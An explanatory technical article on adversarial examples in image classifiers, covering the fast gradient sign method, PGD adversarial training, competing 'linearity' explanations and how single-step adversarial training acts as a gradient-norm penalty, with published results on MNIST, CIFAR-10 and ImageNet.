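# Adversarial regularisation from FGSM to local linearity regularisation, and the linear explanation of adversarial examples

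## What is an adversarial example, and in what senses can a network be linear?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine learning model misclassify it. In the standard case, an attacker adjusts the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) notes the same weakness in object detection, speech recognition and language processing, but image classifiers remain the usual test bed. Adversarial regularisation is a family of training methods meant to remove this weakness by adding to the ordinary training loss a term that penalises sensitivity to small worst-case changes in the input.

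*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are easy to fool because they behave too linearly, and used that view to derive a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) made networks harder to fool by training them to be, in a certain sense, more linear. Whether the two papers conflict depends on what "linear" describes in each.

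### Classifiers, losses and the perturbation radius

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers $x$, one for each pixel and colour channel, and returns a score $f_i(x)$, called a logit, for each class $i$. It predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $\ell(x; y, \theta)$, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label $y$. This loss is near zero when that probability is near 1 and becomes large as the probability approaches 0.

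Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, while an attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input. This input gradient, $\nabla_x \ell$, has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The backpropagation algorithm computes both gradients.

An attack needs a limit on how much it may change, or the attacker could swap in a different picture. The usual limit is the max norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\epsilon$ the perturbation radius. No pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$, but all of them may move at once. The permitted perturbations form a "ball" $B(\epsilon)$, which under this norm has the shape of a cube. Common radii are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet (larger photographs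 in many more classes). Computers store images with values from 0 to 255, so a radius of 4/255 lets each value move up or down by up to four units. That is under 2% of the range, but the attacker may choose the direction of each change, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values.

Qin and colleagues call a network robust at $x$ if its predicted class stays the same for every $\delta$ in the ball, so a single perturbation that changes the class is enough to rule out robustness. This definition is a little artificial, because the max norm only roughly measures whether two pictures look the same to people.

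### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues brought adversarial examples to the attention of deep learning researchers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for a very small change to an image that would make a network mislabel it, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. The exact problem is hard, so they approximated it with box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from many gradient evaluations. The search succeeded reliably. In one case, AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, classified a dog as an ostrich after a change so faint that the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) has to exaggerate it to make it visible in print.

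More oddly, Szegedy and colleagues also found that images built to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different architecture and networks trained on a disjoint part of the training data. They tried training on adversarial examples too and saw some benefit, but each example needed its own run of the optimiser, which took too much computation to be practical.

To explain adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues described the functions that networks learn as "fairly discontinuous". They suggested that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers among the reals, so rare that a random test image is never one, yet so densely spread that one lies close to every image. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues reported similar speculation that deep networks are extremely nonlinear and overfit because of too little regularisation and model averaging. On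 these explanations, the learned function varies sharply between training points and gives wrong outputs in small regions there.

Two of the 2013 results were already hard to reconcile with this explanation. Adversarial examples made for one network also fooled networks trained on other images, whose pockets should have been in different places if overfitting had caused them. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that overfitting could not fully explain the examples. They had also fooled softmax classifiers with no hidden layers, which cannot be wrinkled.

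### Adversarial training and how researchers measure robustness

The obvious remedy is to train on adversarial examples generated against the current model, which is what adversarial training means. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in B(\epsilon)} \ell(x+\delta;\, y, \theta)\right]$$

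The inner maximum is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) still use the formula as the definition in their survey, *Adversarial Training*. It is appealing because a small value amounts to a guarantee against every perturbation in the ball, whatever method an attacker uses to find one.

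Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size; the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general algorithm for it is known. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x^t; y, \theta)\big)\right)$$

The attack starts from a random point in the ball. At each step it computes the input gradient at the current point $x^t$ and moves every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any value that falls outside the ball. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two pixel units each, inside a radius of eight. After the last step, the optimiser updates the weights as though the perturbed image were the training image. Each attack step needs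 another backward pass through the network, so the computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. This later led people to look for regularisation terms that could achieve the same effect with fewer steps.

To see how close PGD comes to the true maximum of the loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended far apart, but their final loss values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based methods will not find a much higher loss. As they acknowledged, it doesn't rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss that no gradient leads to.

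Papers on robustness therefore report two figures. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unchanged images. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a stated attack at a stated radius, and it is only an upper bound on the truth, since a better attack may always turn up. The attacker's knowledge matters too. In a white-box attack the attacker has the weights and can compute the input gradient directly. In a transfer attack the attacker builds adversarial examples on some other model and hopes that they carry over. Mądry and colleagues ran both kinds against a single CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255:

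| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 87.3% |
| White-box, one step (FGSM) | 56.1% |
| White-box, PGD with 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box, PGD with 20 steps | 45.8% |
| Transfer, PGD with 7 steps on an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| Transfer, PGD with 7 steps on a copy that saw only unchanged images | 86.0% |

The same network keeps almost all its accuracy under the weakest transfer attack and loses nearly half of it under the strongest white-box attack. A robust accuracy reported without its attack is nearly meaningless, especially because some networks defeat an attack only through gradient masking, where the gradients no longer lead to adversarial examples that still exist. Robustness also came with lower accuracy on unchanged images, where the same architecture reached 95.2% after ordinary training.

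### Three claims that share the word "linear"

Any attack that steps along the input gradient relies on a first-order Taylor expansion, which predicts the loss near $x$ from its value and slope at $x$:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x)$$

The right-hand side is the tangent plane to the loss surface at $x$. Any differentiable function stays close to its tangent plane if $\delta$ is small enough. For robustness, it matters whether the loss stays close to the plane for perturbations of size $\epsilon$, and this varies from network to network.

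One claim is that a network's logits, the scores it gives each class, are nearly linear in its input. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a handwritten 4 from the MNIST digit set along a single fixed direction in input space and plotted all ten logits. The curves were "conspicuously piecewise linear", with long straight stretches, and wrong classes kept the highest scores over a wide range of distances. The movement went far beyond an imperceptible change, until the image was no longer a digit. The claim is therefore about how the logits respond over long distances, rather than how the loss does. The plot shows only one image and one direction, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

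**Piecewise linearity.** Another claim is a theorem about architecture. Most image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit in the first layer cuts the input space in two along a flat boundary, as *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) describes, and later layers cut the pieces further. Take all the inputs for which the same units are switched on. For those inputs every ReLU merely multiplies by one or by zero, and the whole network collapses into a product of matrices. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, write out the result:

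$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) + J\delta, \qquad J = W^L \Phi^{L-1} W^{L-1} \cdots \Phi^1 W^1$$

Here the $W$ are the weight matrices and the $\Phi$ are diagonal matrices of ones and zeros that record which units are on. Inside one region the equation is exact. (Strictly the network is affine there, a linear map plus a constant, but the literature says linear.)

The number of regions can be extremely large because depth lets a network reuse pieces of its computation exponentially often, as Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) showed in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. Typical networks have far fewer regions than the maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reports that the number along a line through input space grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear, whether trained or untrained, robust or fragile,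 so piecewise linearity cannot by itself explain why one network is easier to fool than another, but the density of regions near the data might. In earlier experiments, the number of regions close to the training images dropped late in training, just as robustness improved. Patel and Montúfar (2024) build on these experiments in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, proving that this density, suitably averaged, bounds how much the network's output varies over the data. This makes the link plausible, though a bound on average variation does not by itself bound the worst case in a ball around an input.

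**Local linearity of the loss.** The remaining claim is that the loss stays close to its first-order Taylor expansion across the whole ball $B(\epsilon)$. Qin and colleagues define the local linearity measure as the largest gap between the two anywhere in the ball. Unlike piecewise linearity, local linearity is a matter of degree and depends on the radius. Mądry and colleagues observed that at small radii the loss is often linear enough for a single step to find nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD, but that at large radii training on single-step examples gave no protection against PGD.

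A network can be locally linear over a ball that spans many ReLU regions if its slope changes little from each region to its neighbour. Roth and colleagues tested local linearity on CIFAR-10 by comparing a network's last hidden layer with its linearised prediction at growing distances from the image. After adversarial training, the prediction stayed accurate over the entire training radius, even in adversarial directions, but it was much worse after ordinary training. A network can also be locally linear without ReLUs. Qin and colleagues replaced them with softplus, a smooth curve of similar shape, so their networks were not piecewise linear.

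The claims about the logits and the loss are the easiest to confuse, but simple cases separate them. Logistic regression, for example, is a two-class model with a single logit that is exactly linear in the input. Its loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the logit, with its sign chosen to be positive when it favours the correct class. Suppose an image has a margin of 5, so that the loss is about 0.007, and a perturbation lowers the margin by 10. The loss rises to about 5.0, but the first-order Taylor expansion predicts only 0.07 because the loss curve is almost flat at the original image. The margin is now −5, so the model misclassifies the image, and the loss is far from its tangent plane even though the logit is exactly linear.

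Now take a network whose output is constant around each training image and switches abruptly somewhere between the classes. Within each ball the loss is flat, so its Taylor expansion is perfect, and no small perturbation does any harm. Yet as a function over the whole input space the network is violently nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues had this kind of function in mind when they pointed out that a shallow linear model cannot stay constant near its training points and also give different points different outputs. A network could therefore follow their advice to be less linear and satisfy Qin and colleagues' demand for a locally linear loss at the same time. (Flatness does the protecting here. A steep plane also matches its Taylor expansion exactly, and an attacker can walk straight up it.)

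The 2014 paper does not distinguish between linearity of the logits and linearity of the cost. It plots the logits, but derives its attack by linearising the cost. Whether networks are "too linear" depends on which function is meant and over what distance linearity is judged.

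## Why did linearity seem to explain adversarial examples?

Goodfellow and colleagues began their 2014 argument with a linear model, which computes a single weighted sum of pixel values. They showed that even this model has adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, then argued that deep networks behave enough like linear models to share the weakness.

### Many small changes add up

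Digital images usually store each pixel value in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. If two inputs differ by less than that in every pixel, there is no good reason to label them differently, but a linear model can still do so.

Such a model multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get an activation, $w^\top x$. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, the activation becomes

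$$w^\top (x+\delta) = w^\top x + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \delta_i$$

The attacker wants the last sum to be as large as possible while no pixel value moves by more than $\epsilon$. Each pixel value has its own term in the sum, so the attacker can settle each change without regard to the others, raising the value by $\epsilon$ where the weight is positive and lowering it by $\epsilon$ where the weight is negative. Every term then equals $\epsilon |w_i|$, the most it can be. The best perturbation is therefore $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and it raises the activation by

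$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the mean absolute weight. (The 2014 paper leaves the $\epsilon$ out of its formula for the perturbation, evidently by a slip, since the growth it states includes it.) The max norm of this perturbation is $\epsilon$ however large the image is, but its effect on the activation can grow in proportion to $n$.

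An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose that every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05 and that $\epsilon$ is 0.25. Changing one pixel by $\epsilon$ moves the activation by only 0.0125, but changing all 784 by $\epsilon$, each in the direction that raises the activation, moves it by 9.8. In logistic regression, a shift of that size can take the activation from −4.9 to 4.9, and the probability of the positive class from under 1% to over 99%.

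Now suppose the attacker instead chooses each sign by tossing a coin. Every pixel value still moves by 0.25, but the contributions mostly cancel. The average change in the activation is zero, and its standard deviation is $0.0125 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.35$. The aligned perturbation changes the activation by 28 standard deviations, so random noise would practically never match it. With weights of equal size this ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, or about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. A classifier can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still fail under a perturbation of the same size that is aligned with its weights. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside a picture. A linear model responds only to the signal aligned with its weights, even if the image contains much stronger signals.

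A small max-norm limit also lets an attacker move the image a long way in Euclidean distance. In *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, a guest lecture at Berkeley, Goodfellow (2016) showed three perturbations of the same image, each with a Euclidean length of 3.96. One changed the true class, a random one left the class unchanged, and the third turned the image into something that belongs to no class. He said his experiments typically used a length of 7, which comes from changing each of 784 pixel values by 0.25.

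The effect grows with $n$ only if the average weight does not shrink as images get larger, and the growth matters only relative to the model's original activation. But the effect was large enough in at least one real case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of unchanged digits. After they shifted every pixel value by 0.25 according to the sign of its weight, the error rate was 99%. The pattern of signs did not resemble anything a person would associate with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

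### From one weighted sum to a deep network

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly. A ReLU is linear for all positive inputs. A maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several weighted sums, is linear until a different sum becomes the largest. Their examples also included the LSTM, a network for processing sequences, which carries information from step to step largely by addition. The older sigmoid unit has an S-shaped response that flattens at both ends, but engineers tune sigmoid networks so that the units operate most of the time on the steep, nearly straight part in the middle.

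Networks use nearly linear units because they make training easier. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the slope of each unit it passes through. A unit on a flat part of its curve has a slope near zero, so hardly any gradient reaches the weights before it and they stop learning. Nearly linear units avoid this problem. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that these units also leave the trained network open to the attack that works on a weighted sum.

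To turn that attack into one for a deep network, hold the weights $\theta$ fixed and replace the loss with its first-order Taylor expansion. The only part that depends on the perturbation is $\delta^\top \nabla_x \ell$, a weighted sum of the changes with the input gradient in the place of $w$. The same reasoning therefore applies pixel by pixel and gives

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x;\, y, \theta)\big)$$

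This is the fast gradient sign method. If the Taylor expansion were exact, the loss would rise by $\epsilon \|\nabla_x \ell\|_1$, or $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's entries. Computing the perturbation takes one backward pass, whereas L-BFGS needed many.

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry. This follows from the max norm, which lets every pixel value change by up to $\epsilon$ regardless of how much the others change. Under a limit on Euclidean length, changing one pixel more would leave less room to change the others, and the same derivation would give the gradient itself, scaled to the permitted length. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as the Fast Gradient L2 method.

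For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst permitted perturbation exactly, even though the loss is curved. The loss always rises as the margin falls, so the perturbation that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. The Taylor expansion may badly underestimate the rise, but FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, which are correct. FGSM's success on a network therefore doesn't prove that the loss is close to linear, since the attack can succeed on a far from linear loss as long as the loss is high enough at the end of the step.

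### What the attack did

In the best-known demonstration, GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet, classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After Goodfellow and colleagues added an FGSM perturbation with $\epsilon$ = 0.007, it classified the image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The change was about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Goodfellow later wrote in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for a data science site, that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image and existed only in the more precise numbers that the network received.

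One panda proves little about how often the attack works. For that, Goodfellow and colleagues ran it on whole test sets:

| Model | Data | $\epsilon$ | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

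These perturbations were perceptible. The radius of 0.25 used on MNIST is about eight times the 8/255 that later became standard for CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that an MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate a shift of a quarter of the range, and that people can still read the digits. For CIFAR-10, they rescaled the images so that pixel values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, which makes the radius of 0.1 about a fifth of a standard deviation.

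"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" took the success of FGSM, which needs only one gradient computation, as evidence for linearity. That success does count against the older picture of the network as an extremely irregular function. If the loss changed direction many times within the perturbation radius, its slope at the original image would be a poor guide to its value at the edge of the ball, and FGSM would do hardly better than a random step. But the attack's success does not show that the network is linear, for the reason given above. Rotating the image slightly towards the gradient also reliably produced adversarial examples, so the exact form of the step cannot matter much.

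Results on ImageNet fit the linear explanation less well. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports an FGSM error rate of around 63–69% for radii from 2 to 32. A linear response would grow sixteenfold over that range, but the error rate varies by only about six points.

Tracing the logits along the FGSM direction gave more direct evidence. In the plot of the handwritten 4, the logits had straight stretches and the adversarial examples filled long unbroken intervals. Only a narrow band around the original image gave the right answer, and once the step was large enough, almost any larger step also gave a wrong one. If adversarial examples were scattered like the rational numbers among the reals, right and wrong answers should have alternated finely along the line. Goodfellow later showed a similar trace for a photograph of a car, with the perturbation scaled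 from −10 to 10 times its size, and the logits were again linear far from the data.

A linear logit becomes more extreme the further an input lies from the training images. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore tested a second prediction, that models built from linear parts should be confident about meaningless inputs. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to classifiers trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever any digit received a probability above 0.5. A maxout network erred on 98.35% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network erred on 93.4% of 1,000 noise images.

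Linearity is only part of the reason. When Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the softmax at the top of the MNIST network with a separate sigmoid for each digit, the error rate on noise images fell from 98.35% to 68%. The softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the network cannot reject every digit at once. Softmax regression, though more linear than the network, erred on only 59.8% of the noise images. The steepness of the logits seems to matter as well as their linearity.

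### A classifier that does not extrapolate

If linear extrapolation causes the trouble, a classifier without it should do better. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, which scores an image by its distance from a template $\mu$:

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \exp\big((x-\mu)^\top \beta\, (x-\mu)\big)$$

The matrix $\beta$ makes the exponent zero at the template and negative elsewhere. Confidence is therefore highest at the template and falls in every direction away from it, whereas the activation of a linear unit grows without limit in half of all directions.

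None of the random noise images fooled the RBF network. Under FGSM at 0.25, it misclassified 55.4% of the MNIST test set, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unchanged digits. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune" in the sense that their confidence is low when they are wrong. This is a weaker property than robustness, because more than half of the digits still got the wrong label and the low confidence is only a warning to anyone who has to act on it. FGSM also relies on a nearly linear response, so it may be a poor attack on an RBF network. An attack with more steps would have made the comparison fairer.

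### Why the same image fools different models

Goodfellow and colleagues called transfer between models the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples, and held that the linear view was the first to explain it. On that view, the direction of the perturbation matters, not the exact point it reaches. A perturbation raises a network's loss if it has a positive dot product with the network's input gradient, and it causes a misclassification if $\epsilon$ is large enough. Many directions meet this condition, so a perturbation made for one model has a fair chance of working on another.

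To explain why different models often give an adversarial example the *same* wrong label, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that all networks trained by current methods resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. Learning algorithms generalise, so different samples of the data produce roughly the same linear weights. Models with similar weights are vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions, which lead to the same wrong classes.

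To test the idea, they made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. On the examples that the maxout network got wrong, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of this gap is because the RBF network made fewer mistakes on these images. The published percentages imply that it misclassified about 29% of them, and the softmax classifier about 65%. A fairer comparison uses only the images that the maxout network and the shallow model both got wrong, and on those the softmax classifier gave the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

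The 84.6% is high for a model with no hidden layers, and it is what one would expect if the deep network were making a linear classifier's mistakes. The RBF network's 54.3% is harder to interpret. It is far above the 11% or so that uniform guessing among the nine wrong digits would give. The RBF network also matched the softmax classifier's wrong label 53.6% of the time, from which Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that even the RBF network has a strong linear component. But the perturbation may instead have pushed some digits towards others that they already resemble, so that any reasonable classifier would tend to make the same mistake. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of the errors that models have in common.

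"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested two rival explanations. The first was that adversarial examples exploit quirks of individual networks, which would cancel out if many networks were averaged. To test this, twelve maxout networks were trained on MNIST with different random seeds and averaged. FGSM perturbations aimed at the whole ensemble gave it an error rate of 91.1%, and perturbations aimed at just one member still gave it 87.9%, so the weakness was not a quirk of individual training runs. But the twelve networks had the same architecture and training data, so they would have shared any weakness that came from either, whether or not linearity caused it.

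The other idea was that ordinary classifiers fail because they learn only to separate classes, not what real images look like. A generative model, which learns the distribution of the images, might then resist adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that can also classify digits directly. Its error rate was 0.88% on unchanged MNIST images and 97.5% under FGSM at 0.25. They acknowledged that another kind of generative training might still help. Goodfellow later gave a reason to doubt this. Two generative models can describe the images almost equally well but divide them among the classes very differently, so a training criterion that measures only how well a model describes the images cannot reliably choose the better division.

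### Sufficient cause or primary cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues argue in the body of their paper that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is *sufficient* to cause adversarial examples. In the abstract they make a stronger claim, that the linear nature of neural networks is the *primary cause* of their vulnerability.

The arithmetic of the weighted sum and the 99% error rate on 3s and 7s establish the first claim. A perfectly linear model with hardly any capacity to overfit can still fail on nearly every image. Extreme nonlinearity is therefore not needed to explain adversarial examples, contrary to the speculation of the time.

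For the second claim to hold, deep networks would also have to be nearly linear over the distances that attacks use, and making a network less linear, with everything else held equal, would have to make it harder to fool. The logit plots are only weak evidence for the first condition, since they mostly cover much longer distances. The main evidence for the second condition is the RBF network, which differs from a maxout network in much more than linearity. It is shallow, has low capacity and generalises poorly.

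Some of Goodfellow's later observations fit poorly with the stronger claim. In his article on misconceptions, he reported adversarial examples for every kind of model that he and his colleagues had tested, including nearest neighbour, which labels an image by finding the most similar training example. In the 2016 lecture he added decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no thresholds and have no slope to follow. He also listed "various non-linear units" among the failed defences. These observations show that other kinds of model can be vulnerable without linearity, though it could still be the main cause in neural networks.

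The linear explanation still became popular. Tanay and Griffin (2016) described it as generally accepted in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, though they argued for a different one. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), including Goodfellow himself, proposed the geometry of the data as the cause.

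### Easy to train, easy to fool

Goodfellow and colleagues predicted a basic tension between designing models that are easy to train because they are linear and designing models that use nonlinear effects to resist attack. They suggested that better optimisation methods might one day remove this tension by making more nonlinear models trainable.

A linear unit responds to every input that lies in a certain direction, so it catches most members of a class but also many things outside it. An RBF unit responds only near its template and misses most of the class. Goodfellow and colleagues looked for something in between by trying various networks with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks. Every one that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its own training data. They gave no figures, and the attempts show at most that the optimisers of 2014 could not train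 such networks.

The prediction also allows for robust networks without a new kind of unit. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer can represent practically any function to any desired accuracy if the layer has enough units, including functions that are flat around every training image. So a network of ReLUs can represent a robust function, but nothing in ordinary training pushes it towards one, since the loss measures only how well the network labels the unmodified training images. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained for robustness directly by adding FGSM examples to the loss. Mądry and colleagues later made an ordinary architecture considerably more robust in a similar way, using a stronger attack, which suggests that the tension is less strict than Goodfellow and colleagues feared in 2014.

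## How does training on a single-step attack act as a regularisation term?

Goodfellow and colleagues put the attack inside the training objective. For each training image they computed an FGSM perturbation against the current weights, then minimised a weighted average of the loss on the original image and the loss on the perturbed one:

$$\tilde\ell(x) = \alpha\,\ell(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x))\big)$$

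Their first guess for $\alpha$, 0.5, worked well enough that they tried no other value. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* traces adversarial regularisation back to the second term of this objective. Kurakin and colleagues later scaled it up to ImageNet, and Qin and colleagues replaced it with a penalty on departures from linearity.

### From a perturbed image to a gradient penalty

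The objective looks like a way of adding training data, but a Taylor expansion turns it into ordinary training plus a penalty. An FGSM step raises a linear loss by $\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$, the sum of absolute values, is called the L1 norm. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$\tilde\ell(x) \approx \ell(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the penalty has weight $\epsilon/2$. To first order, training on FGSM examples therefore penalises a network when its loss changes steeply with the input pixels, and the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty.

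Other limits on the attacker lead to other penalties. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, and Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derived the general rule. If the attacker must keep the $p$-norm of the perturbation below $\epsilon$, a linear loss can rise by at most

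$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

The $q$-norm is called the dual of the $p$-norm. The dual of the max norm is the L1 norm, which gives the FGSM penalty. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so if the attack is limited in Euclidean norm, the penalty is the Euclidean length of the gradient. If the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker should change only the pixel with the largest absolute gradient entry, by the full amount allowed, and the penalty is the absolute value of that entry.

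Lyu and colleagues preferred the Euclidean penalty to the L1 penalty, which they thought unnatural because it does not treat all directions alike. The choice may matter little in practice. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with each penalty, suitably rescaled, and found almost identical trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability. The L1 and Euclidean norms of the gradient were nearly proportional across their networks, so shrinking one also shrank the other.

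### Logistic regression, where the attack is exact

For logistic regression the worst case needs no Taylor expansion. With a label $y$ of 1 or −1 and a constant $b$ added to the weighted sum, the margin is $y(w^\top x+b)$, and FGSM lowers it by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. The loss is the softplus function, $\zeta(z)=\log(1+e^z)$, applied to minus the margin. Training on the worst case therefore means minimising the average of

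$$\zeta\big(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x+b)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues print this expression with $y$ multiplying the whole bracket, including $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, which is right only for $y=1$. For $y=-1$, their version subtracts the penalty, so larger weights would seem to protect the model.

The expression resembles L1 weight decay, an older technique that adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the training loss to keep weights small, but the adversarial penalty sits inside the softplus. In the earlier example, with 784 weights of size 0.05 and a radius of 0.25, $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ is 9.8. An image with a margin of 15 still has a margin of 5.2 after the attack. Its worst-case loss is about 0.006, and shrinking the weights further would hardly lower it. An image with a margin of 5 ends up at −4.8, on the wrong side of the boundary, with a loss of about 4.8. The softplus is almost a straight line there,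 so the penalty acts at nearly full strength.

The adversarial penalty shrinks on images that the model classifies correctly by a large enough margin. L1 weight decay stays equally strong however large the margins are, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues described it as more "worst case" than adversarial training. The adversarial penalty shrinks only if the model can reach such margins. If the model already underfits, adversarial training makes the underfitting worse.

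With more than two classes, weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do even more, because it treats each class's logit as though it could be perturbed independently. Usually no single perturbation lines up with every class's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this effect when they applied L1 weight decay to the first layer of a maxout network on MNIST. A coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the radius that worked well for adversarial training, left the network stuck with over 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients let it train but brought no benefit.

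Logistic regression also shows where the gradient penalty and the FGSM objective differ. The loss is almost flat at a margin of 5, so penalising its slope there would do almost nothing to correct an image that the attack causes the model to misclassify. Training on the perturbed image uses the true loss at the end of the step, so it keeps increasing the margin until it exceeds $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. The two objectives agree only if the attack shifts the margin by much less than the distance over which the loss curve bends, roughly one unit.

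### Results on handwritten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues tested their objective on a maxout network that already used dropout, a regularisation method that switches off random units during training. The network classified MNIST digits without built-in knowledge of which pixels are neighbours. Adversarial training lowered its test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. That is ten fewer mistakes on a test set of 10,000 digits, a difference that could easily be luck.

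"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. With it, the error on held-out digits levelled off while the error on adversarial versions of them was still changing, so the paper used the adversarial error to decide when to stop training. Four of five training runs reached 0.77% and the fifth 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%. This was the best published result on permutation-invariant MNIST, though statistically indistinguishable from the previous best of 0.79%. The improvement over 1.14% is much less likely to be due to chance, but the new stopping rule may account for some of it.

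A later experiment also found a gain, but it complicates the explanation. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers on the same task. Adversarial training under the max norm reduced its error from 1.11% to 0.79%, but training the network to give similar outputs before and after a *random* perturbation also reduced the error, to 0.84%. Most of the improvement on unchanged digits therefore did not depend on finding the worst direction.

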